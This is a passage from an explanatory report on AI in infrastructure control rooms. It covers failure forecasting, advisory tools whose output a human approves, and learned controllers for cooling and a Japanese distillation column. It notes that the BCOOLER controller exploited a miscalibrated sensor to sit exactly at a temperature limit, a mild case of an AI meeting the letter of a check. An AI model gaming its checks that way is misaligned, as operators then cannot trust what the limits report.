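Inspections can also miss faults. On the morning of 25 March, engineers checked G-REDL's chip detectors after the first alert and found no particles, but the flake was found later that day. *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, a review of the two accidents by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, cites the 1986 crash of a Chinook helicopter off Shetland, which killed 45 people. The visual inspections in the Chinook's maintenance manual could not reveal early fatigue cracks in the gear that broke.

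Maintenance can also introduce faults or hide them. Engineers had replaced G-REDL's rotor head on 1 March 2009. The same job had left metal particles in the gearboxes of other helicopters, so the engineer who found the flake didn't think it unusual.

In the pump example, opening 1,000 pumps twice a year means about 167 openings a month. Once the model is running, those inspections reduce missed failures from 1 to 0.2 a month, so they prevent only 0.8. If more than about one opening in 200 left behind a new fault that the model also missed, the inspections would cause more unexpected failures than they prevented. A utility that knows its technicians often damage seals when they open a pump has a good reason to consider a credit.

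The Super Puma's manufacturer made a similar argument in 1986, when it stopped supporting laboratory analysis of gearbox oil, which can find particles too small for a chip detector. The manufacturer conceded that the analysis revealed some faults early, but said that it added costs and led to unjustified gearbox removals, and that waiting for the conventional warnings never jeopardised safety. Jarvis and Sleight recommend adding another way to detect deterioration, such as oil analysis, though they don't claim that oil analysis would have saved G-REDL.

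The manufacturer's case depended on the conventional warnings arriving in time, and in both accidents they did not. The argument for credit is strongest where failures are frequent enough to measure what both the model and the inspections miss, and where a missed failure is tolerable. This may be true of sewage pumps, but it is not true of a rare fracture that brings down a helicopter, because years of success provide little evidence about a kind of failure that has not yet occurred.

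### How aviation authorities grant credit

Aviation authorities require more than a fitted monitor before other checks can be dropped. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority requires the manufacturer of a vibration monitoring system to put it through a controlled introduction to service before approval. The approval covers how well the system detects faults, how its thresholds will change with experience and who will support it. Jarvis and Sleight recommended adding reports on the condition of parts removed from helicopters, so that operators could learn whether the monitor had been accurate.

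An operator can also ask to postpone a particular check. A Super Puma operator had to justify the request to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's specialists and an engineer approved by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, reviewed it, and the operator's national authority then had to agree. G-REDL's operator had done this before, when engineers found particles in the gearbox of another helicopter that was away from base, and got permission to fly it home for the required work. On 25 March 2009 nobody asked for permission to leave the gearbox closed, because the engineers did not realise they were departing from the manual.

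A design's certification can also take credit for an alarm. The planet gears were certified on the assumption that flakes would give a warning, but the rules required only that a gearbox have chip detectors, not how well they had to work. The FAA reports that European rules now require manufacturers to show that the detectors can catch the debris a gearbox might produce in service.

In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its task, if people or other systems fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, EASA proposes qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk. A failure forecaster could therefore need extensive qualification in one workshop but none in another that fully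 and independently checks its forecasts.

The word "fully" makes EASA's condition demanding. Technicians who open only the pumps that the model flags are verifying its alarms, but not its healthy ratings for the hundreds of other pumps. If the model misses a fault, nobody opens that pump. To meet the condition, the utility would also have to check the unflagged pumps by a method that doesn't depend on the model or its sensors.

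CISA and its partners pay less attention to missed failures in their example of a business case for AI. A fictional company wants software that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk listed is that a wrong prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. The requirements do include reliable detection of failures, and elsewhere the guidance warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety-critical information that the AI misses.

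If the company keeps inspecting the generator, early replacement may well be the main new risk. The example doesn't specify whether inspections will continue, and cutting them is an obvious way to seek a 15 per cent saving. If the company does cut them, the list of risks should also include the generator failing after the software has rated it healthy.

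## AI that recommends while a person decides

An advisory system proposes a specific action, such as reconfiguring a substation, holding a train or starting a pump, whereas people who receive a failure forecast must work out the response themselves. Developers often cite human approval of the proposed action as the reason the system is safe.

### Systems in use and on trial

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to deal with congestion, when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can often relieve a line by changing the connections inside substations, but there are too many combinations to try by hand. As Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool*, the first version covers nine substations. It spends about an hour in the evening searching for switching schedules for the next day and usually selects 20 to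 30. Operators compare how well each schedule relieves the lines and how much switching it needs, then choose one and arrange the switching themselves.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, is working on a different control-room problem, the large number of alarms operators receive. Its program aLLarMa uses a language model to answer operators' questions about alarms and grid data. In a public webinar, EPRI (2026) presented a version that also suggests basic actions. EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations, or invented answers, but reports no test results in its slides.

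Train dispatchers have much less time. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail network, is piloting software that helps dispatchers decide which train goes first when two need the same track. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) lists six pilot areas, with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. The software recommends changes to the trains' order, tracks or lines. Each run has 60 seconds to find a solution and typically looks about 20 minutes ahead. A mathematical optimiser finds the solution, and machine learning only supplies hints that speed up the search. DB InfraGO must not discriminate between train companies, so it wanted a method that can prove how close a solution is to the best possible one. The dispatcher reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main screen and phones a signal setter, who carries it out.

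The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched an AI planning tool called SMART in the Washington area on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en-route control centres on 10 November. SMART uses about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it plans hours, days or weeks ahead. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

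The European research project AI4REALNET is developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027 (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). Its air traffic work concerns sectors, the blocks into which controllers divide airspace. A supervisor splits busy sectors and merges quiet ones, one or two hours ahead for a planned event, or within minutes if a controller falls ill. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli et al., 2025) describes software that would predict when sectors need changing, then either recommend a plan or implement it automatically.

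Advisory systems for pump scheduling are harder to find. AI4REALNET doesn't cover water networks, and Melbourne's optimiser and RLCore's commercial software both adjust equipment themselves. The example here is therefore the hypothetical scheduler at Sugarloaf.

| System | What it proposes | Time to decide | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, Dutch grid | Substation switching for the next day | An evening | Operators must handle the congestion another way |
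| DB InfraGO's assistant, German railways | Changes of train order, track or line | Minutes | Trains follow the existing plan |
| SMART, US airspace | Routes and departure times | Usually hours or more | Flights keep their existing routes and times |
| Pump scheduler (hypothetical) | The next day's pumping plan | Several hours | Depends on the design |

The last entry affects who controls the station. The utility could have the station keep its ordinary level-based rules until the operator accepts the new plan, or it could have the plan take effect at midnight unless the operator objects. The second option is convenient on a quiet night, but it gives the scheduler control authority whenever the operator is busy, asleep or looking at another screen, even though the utility may still call the scheduler advisory.

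### The approval argument

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company built SMART, argued for human approval in an interview reported in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). He said the AI does the computation, but traffic managers choose whether to take its advice: "they are the decider, they are the judge". On this view, a bad recommendation can do no harm unless a person approves it.

The argument needs three premises:

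1. The person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.
2. The person has time to do so.
3. The person is free in practice to refuse.

All three premises have to hold at once. Suppose people could recognise 90 per cent of bad recommendations given enough time, have enough time in 90 per cent of those cases, and feel free to refuse in 90 per cent of the cases where they do have time. They would then stop about 73 per cent of bad recommendations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and let more than a quarter through, even though each premise looks fairly sound on its own.

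Some systems have protections besides human approval. If SMART recommends a poor route and a manager accepts it, controllers still separate the aircraft, so the likely result is delay or extra work. A bad pumping plan at Sugarloaf would still have to pass through the PLC. The approval argument matters most where no such protection exists or where it doesn't cover what is being recommended.

### Recognising a bad recommendation

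People who work with automated advice are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

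People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. But an operator who distrusts the software in general may reject good advice and still accept some bad advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't measure how often people miss problems that the software doesn't flag.

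Both experiments used tasks far from a control room, which probably affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Grid operators and dispatchers are experts doing their own jobs, so experiments on online workers may well overstate how biased operators and dispatchers are. However, most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which are hard to check, and choosing tonight how to run tomorrow's grid is also a prediction.

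These studies tested explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output, so explanations evidently do not reliably prevent automation bias. Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations often fall short because users have to take them on trust. They prefer tools that let operators explore the alternatives. GridOptions does some of this by showing evidence for and against a range of options, instead of a single answer to accept or reject. It also recalculates each shortlisted schedule with the simulator TenneT already uses in its operations, so operators don't have to rely on the faster approximations used in the search. This checks the search but not the power forecast, because the search and the simulator use the same one. If the forecast is wrong, the figures for every option will be wrong.

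TenneT tested GridOptions on all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) report that nobody failed any of the 11 steps in a guided exercise, although some operators needed help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. The three operators who went on to rate workload and usability found the tool easy to use. The researchers acknowledge that the test included no poor suggestions, so it doesn't show whether operators would catch the tool's mistakes. An earlier study designed for this kind of question, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, reported on a single pilot participant.

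Operators are most likely to catch an error when they have information that the software doesn't. DB InfraGO's assistant, for instance, doesn't account for whether two journeys need the same crew or rolling stock, partly because it lacks the data. It may therefore recommend holding a train whose driver is due to take out another service 10 minutes later. The recommendation can be provably close to optimal for the trains in the model and still be a bad idea. Dispatchers can see this at once if they know the rosters, but have little chance otherwise.

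### Language models on grid questions

Recognizing wrong answers matters especially with assistants based on language models, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. In December 2025 EPRI published a test of how often leading models were wrong about power systems. According to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, 94 experts wrote and reviewed the test's more than 2,100 questions and answers.

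Models scored much lower when they had to write their own answers than when they chose from a list. In slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), four models that could search the web all scored 88 per cent on multiple-choice questions, with harder questions counting for more. On written answers, GPT-5 scored 67 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63 and Grok 4 52. On expert-level questions, the top models scored between 46 and 71 per cent, according to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025). Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports a lower top score, 63 per cent for GPT-5. The written answers are the better guide to control-room use, because an operator who asks what to do about an alarm doesn't give the model a list of answers to choose from.

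These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced all of those tested. EPRI has turned the test into a live benchmark and adds models as it evaluates them. *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* reports that models perform well on many standard questions but are still less accurate on expert-level questions and short written answers. EPRI next plans trials inside utilities to measure accuracy, trust and effects on operations. Those trials should be more informative, since even a perfect score on written questions wouldn't show how well an assistant works when a sensor is faulty or how an operator responds to its advice.

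EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and have limited impact, such as drafting and summarising. This advice is sensible, but it excludes many of the decisions operators would most like help with.

### Having time to check

Maintenance planners often have days or weeks to consider a recommendation. If the failure forecaster at Sugarloaf suggests replacing a bearing next month, the planner can ask a technician to listen to the pump first. Traffic managers using SMART usually have hours, train dispatchers have minutes, and grid operators may have from a few minutes to an evening.

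Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and the switching that would relieve it takes 10. The operator then has 5 minutes to notice the alarm, get a recommendation, check it and approve it. The grid assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in under three seconds, which leaves the operator almost all of that time. A faster assistant would hardly help, because the operator's own steps take much longer.

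Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, watched TenneT operators at work and found that uncertainty falls as the moment of action approaches, while time pressure rises. The evening before, an operator can study a recommendation carefully, but the wind forecast behind it may be wrong. Ten minutes before an overload, the operator knows what is happening but may have no time to compare the options. One remedy is to prepare and check plans for several different forecasts in advance, so that the operator only has to choose between them.

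DB InfraGO designed the assistant in the German rail pilot mainly for stressful periods with many conflicts between trains. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers fail to carry out its recommendations especially in those periods, because reading the separate window, finding the trains and phoning the signal setter takes too long. If 10 conflicts arise in 20 minutes, a dispatcher has an average of two minutes for each, including the call. The shortage of time makes the software useless but not dangerous, since an unused recommendation changes nothing. It would become dangerous if approval were so quick that dispatchers could accept recommendations without checking them.

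It is less clear whether people under time pressure accept more bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes the existing evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Still, an operator who has one minute cannot do a proper check that takes three, however sceptical they are.

### Will grids outrun their operators?

Some researchers believe that grid operators will soon be unable to manage without AI. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work at the French grid company RTE, argue that operators face more information, uncertainty, software and coordination with others. They say the traditional approach of putting everything on screens for people to supervise can no longer scale. Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI similarly told Behr (2021), in *Wanted*, that operators were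 "already stretched to the limit" and that low-carbon options make the grid exponentially harder to operate. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, while rooftop panels and car chargers add many small sources and loads that operators don't control.

The researchers cited a competition in which AI programs run a simulated grid during emergencies. According to its organisers, the winning program in 2020 handled five tasks at once, while the most capable people manage three. The organisers also reported that such programs eventually fail in some emergencies that humans could probably solve, and recommended pairing the programs with people.

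There is good evidence that the work is getting harder. TenneT has had to refuse new connections in parts of the Netherlands, postpone maintenance and pay much more for changes in generation to relieve lines. It is less certain that operators will be overwhelmed. A simulated competition doesn't test the colleagues, procedures and safety margins that a real control room relies on, and the people predicting this also develop the assistants. High-voltage grids have also continued to run without widespread AI decision support. In 2021 Renshaw expected widespread adoption to take 5 to 15 years, and in 2025 Viebahn and colleagues still described the technology as being in its infancy in the control rooms of those grids.

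If the researchers are right, though, an operator who can't follow the grid unaided may not be able to judge the AI's advice about it either. But checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A person could never compare every possible combination of substation connections, but can run one proposal through a trusted simulator and see whether any line exceeds its limit. Human approval can therefore still work on a more complex grid if operators have a quick, independent way to test each proposal, but probably not if their only evidence is the AI's own explanation.

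### Being free to refuse

Most of the evidence about whether people are free to reject an AI's recommendation comes from complaints and from the design of the systems, because nobody's job was at risk in the experiments on automation bias.

SMART has drawn many of these complaints. The controllers' union said it had no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation (KRCU, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and many controllers work mandatory overtime. In a letter, lawmakers said several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). A second letter, in November, cited reports of possible retaliation against FAA staff who questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*,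 2026).

These are allegations, mostly from the administration's political opponents, and the FAA maintains that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. If the allegations are true, they undermine human approval, because staff without training have little basis for refusing a recommendation and staff who fear for their careers have a reason to accept it.

Targets can have the same effect without any threat. AVweb reports that in the FAA's early results, 180 flights were rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. If an employer judged managers by totals like these, every refusal would count against them, including the correct ones.

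Operators also risk more blame for overruling the software than for following it, because they can point to the software if its recommendation was wrong but have to defend a mistaken override alone. DB InfraGO can prove that a solution is close to optimal, which helps it show that it treats train companies fairly. The same proof could make it harder for a dispatcher to defend refusing the solution, even if the dispatcher refused because the model lacked a crew roster.

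Small design choices also affect how readily people refuse recommendations. DB InfraGO lets dispatchers rate recommendations anonymously with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so they can criticise the software without personal risk. It also plans to move the recommendations into the main control system, where a dispatcher will accept one with a click and the signal setter will then accept or reject it. The two will need to call each other only if they disagree. This should fix the problem of unused recommendations, because accepting one currently requires a phone call and ignoring it requires nothing. But disagreeing will then take more effort than accepting, and in the experiment with 2,784 participants, extra effort was one of the things that made people leave errors uncorrected.

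### Nominal and effective approval

Human approval is effective if the person would usually stop a bad recommendation, and nominal if they have to click or sign but would seldom stop one. The two can look the same on an organisation chart and even in control room records.

The obvious sign is the refusal rate. If operators have approved all of the last 1,000 recommendations, either the software is excellent or nobody is checking. A higher refusal rate is not proof of checking, however. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, and compare three operators:

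| Operator | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Refusal rate | Bad ones carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Refuses at random | about 1 | about 44 | 4.5% | about 19 |
| Checks each one | 16 | about 29 | 4.5% | 4 |

The last two operators have the same refusal rate, but one stops 80 per cent of the bad recommendations and the other about 5 per cent. Agreement rates have the same weakness as a measure of automation bias, because people may agree with the AI when it is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a more precise measure, which counts the cases where a person reaches the correct answer and then abandons it for the AI's wrong one.

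Telling the operators apart requires knowing which recommendations were bad. A utility can review refusals and approvals afterwards, but outcomes are often ambiguous and real errors may be rare. A better method is to plant errors, either in a simulator or in a live system that blocks the planted action. The test needs enough errors, because an operator who catches 10 out of 10 could still be missing up to about 26 per cent of such errors, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Catching 30 out of 30 lowers that limit to about 10 per cent.

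The tests should include busy shifts as well as quiet ones, and some errors that the operator can't find by looking at the recommendation alone. At Sugarloaf, for example, a tester could give the scheduler an old reservoir reading or remove one of its warnings.

Records of how people use the software can help show whether they are really reviewing its recommendations. Viebahn and colleagues recorded three TenneT operators opening detailed tables of line loads before they settled on a strategy. If an operator regularly approves a schedule within two seconds, without opening those tables, the approval is probably nominal. Speed isn't conclusive, though, because the recorded operators sometimes skipped the final screens when they already knew which switches were involved. Tracking what happens after a refusal is also useful, because people are more likely to refuse the next bad recommendation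 if managers record the reason, pass it to the developers and don't penalise the operator when the software proves to have been right.

AI4REALNET could provide such a test if it also counted how many wrong recommendations the operators refuse. Its evaluation plan already contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with simulated cyberattacks and failures, and it measures operators' trust and workload, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

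Even the basic figures are missing for SMART. At a hearing on 1 December 2026, a member of Congress asked FAA administrator Bryan Bedford which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems but named no specific benchmarks, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The FAA's early results don't include how many recommendations managers declined, so the 180 rerouted flights could be nearly all or a small fraction of those SMART proposed to change.

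## AI that controls, how it works and where it has been tried

An advisory system becomes a controller when its recommendations take effect without a person's approval. Google made that change in its data centres because operators found the AI's cooling advice useful but tiring to carry out by hand. The software's authority depended on details such as how far it could change a temperature and who could switch it off, which the word "autonomous" does not specify.

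### Six questions about authority

Six questions define how much control authority a system has:

1. Which variables may the system change?
2. How far may it move them?
3. How fast may it move them?
4. How long can it act before anyone looks?
5. Can anyone undo the change?
6. Who can stop the system?

The most a controller can change a setting between operator checks is the smaller of its permitted range and its speed multiplied by the time between checks. For example, a controller that may move a valve by 2 percentage points every five minutes can move it 24 points between hourly checks. Limiting the valve to within 10 points of its normal position would reduce that drift to 10. A utility that can't spare anyone to check more often can therefore get some of the same protection by slowing the controller down or narrowing its range.

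Undoing a command is often easier than undoing its effects. An operator can restore a pump's old speed in seconds, but can't recover water that has already spilled into a river. Some commands are also slow to reverse. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for chillers, the machines that cool water for a large building's air conditioning. To protect the chillers, a rule stopped them from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so a chiller switched off by mistake might not be able to restart right away.

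In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose six similar dimensions, including the scope and speed of actions, how tight the limits are and how the system can be overridden. They also consider how strongly one action affects later choices. For example, water pumped from a reservoir tonight is not available tomorrow. They argue mainly that more autonomous systems need more explicit constraints, because rare failures can matter more than average performance.

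Developers use "autonomous" without answering any of these six questions. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial controls, defines autonomous control AI as AI that works out the best control method by itself and can cope, to some extent, with situations it has not met before. That definition describes only how the software decides. Developers apply the word both to Yokogawa's best-known installation, which moves two valves on one distillation column, and to the robotaxis that Waymo calls fully autonomous, which choose their own lanes and speeds on public roads.

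### How a learned controller works

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, built a reinforcement learning controller called BCOOLER. They developed it with Trane, which supplies building management systems.

The controller starts from the state, a list of measurements that describes the plant at one moment. Every five minutes, BCOOLER received 50 temperatures, flows and equipment readings, which the team had selected from 176. An action is a set of changes the controller can make. Each of BCOOLER's actions had 12 parts, including a target temperature for each chiller and the number of water pumps running.

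BCOOLER learned to maximise a score, called the reward, which for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used. Using less energy therefore earned a higher reward, and with that reward alone, the best policy would be to switch the plant off. To prevent this, the team added 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the measurements. BCOOLER could always obey the action limits by never sending a value outside them. But measurements such as water temperature depended on the weather and the building, so it had to predict whether they would stay within their limits.

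Ten neural networks learned from past data to predict the average power use over the 15 minutes after each action, and the highest or lowest value each measurement with a limit would reach in that time. The networks had the same design but different random starting points. When they disagreed, the controller treated the prediction as uncertain.

To choose an action, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidates and discarded any that might break a limit. If μ is the average prediction for a measurement, σ is the spread among the ten networks and *u* is an upper limit, an action survived only if

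μ + σ ≤ *u*.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). An action with a predicted temperature of 44.6°F and a spread of 0.6°F fails the test because they add up to 45.2°F. Suppose two other actions pass. One has a predicted power use of 400 kilowatts with a spread of 30, and the other 410 kilowatts with a spread of 5. BCOOLER would normally choose the second because its total is 415 kilowatts, compared with 430 for the first.

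In 5 per cent of decisions the system explored instead, favouring actions that looked promising but had uncertain results. It then subtracted the spread, so the first action looked better, at 370 kilowatts against 405. The team added the results to the training data and retrained the networks every day. The system was experimenting on working buildings, although every action it tried had passed the same tests against the limits.

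The team needed the experiments because the plant's conventional program had used many of the same settings throughout the year, leaving too little variety in the records. Networks trained on those records predicted energy use well from the weather and the building's demand but made almost no use of the settings. Such a model can look accurate and still be useless for choosing settings. Engineers therefore wrote tests based on their knowledge of the plant, such as checking that a model predicted higher energy use for two chillers than for one when little cooling was needed. The team eventually trained BCOOLER only on data from periods when it controlled the plant, although the conventional program had produced about ten times as much data.

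A controller trained in a simulator can make mistakes without affecting a real plant, but it may learn the simulator's errors along with the plant's behaviour. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, while Yokogawa built a simulator of its distillation column from the plant's data.

### Set points and valves

BCOOLER mostly chose set points for conventional controllers. If it chose 44°F for the water, each chiller's control loop brought the water to that temperature and held it there. The building management system also checked each command and could change it before passing it on. With this arrangement, simple, well-understood equipment makes the fast corrections. If the AI stops responding, the chiller keeps holding the last temperature it received.

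A controller that drives a valve directly has no such loop beneath it. It has to respond to each disturbance itself, and if it freezes, the valve stays where it is while the process drifts. Direct control suits processes that standard loops handle badly, but it makes the plant more dependent on the limits and alarms around the AI. It can also be too fast for people to follow. In an interview for Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), the Yokogawa executive Hiroshi Tanoguchi said the company's AI could run control cycles as short as a hundredth of a second.

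A set point can be unsafe, because a good conventional controller will follow a bad one accurately. A single system can also both choose set points and control equipment more directly. BCOOLER set temperatures for other controllers to reach, but it also decided how many pumps to run. The team used separate handwritten rules to choose the number of chillers, because the effects of that decision lasted much longer than 15 minutes.

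### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016 Google introduced software that recommended how to adjust fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to follow the recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators learned useful practices from the system but wanted the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling cooling directly in several data centres. It made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which would be a heavy load for anyone approving each one.

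Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions in which it had little confidence and checked the rest against limits that operators had set. The local control system then checked each command against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

The improvement over past performance grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Google had deliberately kept the controller within a narrower range than the one that would save the most energy. The 30 per cent figure and the earlier 40 per cent figure may not measure the same thing, so the gap between them may not show how much energy saving Google gave up by limiting the range. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the earlier figure as a reduction of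 "up to" 40 per cent and warns that published savings often aren't comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics also faulted the 40 per cent figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. A comparison with past performance also can't rule out the effect of other changes at the same sites.

There is some doubt about what kind of AI Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. A paper by Luo and colleagues comes close to being such a source, since it describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters less than it might seem, because software that predicts the next 15 minutes and searches for the safe action that uses the least energy resembles the predictive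 control that engineers already used.

The later trials in commercial buildings provide better evidence of savings. Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional program took control on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial complex, and it kept measurements within their limits about as often as the conventional program did.

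Trane had tuned that program before the trials, so savings at a typical plant might be larger. Savings might be smaller in a hot summer, because BCOOLER saved less when the weather was warm and demand was high. Equipment running near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. BCOOLER ran only on alternate days, so it controlled each site for only about 45 days.

The trials showed that setting the limits takes a lot of work. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, and when this left BCOOLER with no permitted action, it handed control back to the conventional program. Staff at Trane or on the AI team could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

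BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER saved energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe to exactly 45°F. This was the right choice if the main pipe's sensor was accurate, but if that sensor had been reading 2°F low, the water sent out would have been too warm.

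*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the two trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Commercial work has continued elsewhere. Jim Gao, who wrote Google's 2018 account with Chris Gamble, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI for data centres. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists a liquid-cooling project from March 2026 with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital. It also lists a September deployment at Aligned Data Centers that it says gives operators insights, so some customers are apparently buying advice rather than control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says that evidence from deployments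 has not kept up with the algorithms.

### A distillation column in Japan

The longest run of a reinforcement-learning controller among these cases is at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from other liquids that boil at similar temperatures. Operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, which saved steam.

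The plant had tried to do this with its main control system and with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to coordinate several adjustments, but neither had worked. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the company had looked for a task like this and did not want to replace controllers that already worked. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes the stages that followed.

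The AI first learned on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain an action or see a clear energy benefit. Operators then spent six months reading its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the AI set the valves itself. It was, in Sakura's words, "never the only safety barrier": it worked within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on.

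The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. The companies continued the trial for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Sakura.

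Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to hold the liquid level in this column, a figure that doesn't apply to the whole plant. The companies did not alternate the AI with operators as Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER with Trane's program, so it is harder to know how much of the saving came from the AI. The long run without trouble is more persuasive than the percentage, although the only accounts of it come from the supplier, its customer and coverage that the supplier paid for.

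Yokogawa's accounts also disagree on one point. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, which Yokogawa presents as a sign of robustness. *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version starting work after the shutdown, in April 2022. Engineers can reasonably improve a model between runs, but doing so weakens the evidence that the original would have kept working after the plant changed.

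According to the same account, the operators could switch the AI off, but they phoned a manager several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they were allowed to, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not expected. Staff later said they felt comfortable with the system, and one rated its reliability at 100 per cent. Operators who trust a controller that much may be slower to stop it when it goes wrong.

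### Water, power grids and trains

Melbourne Water's pump optimiser, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, has been in control for longer than the AI at Yokkaichi. RLCore's software for water utilities does use reinforcement learning, but the founders still base their savings estimate on simulation.

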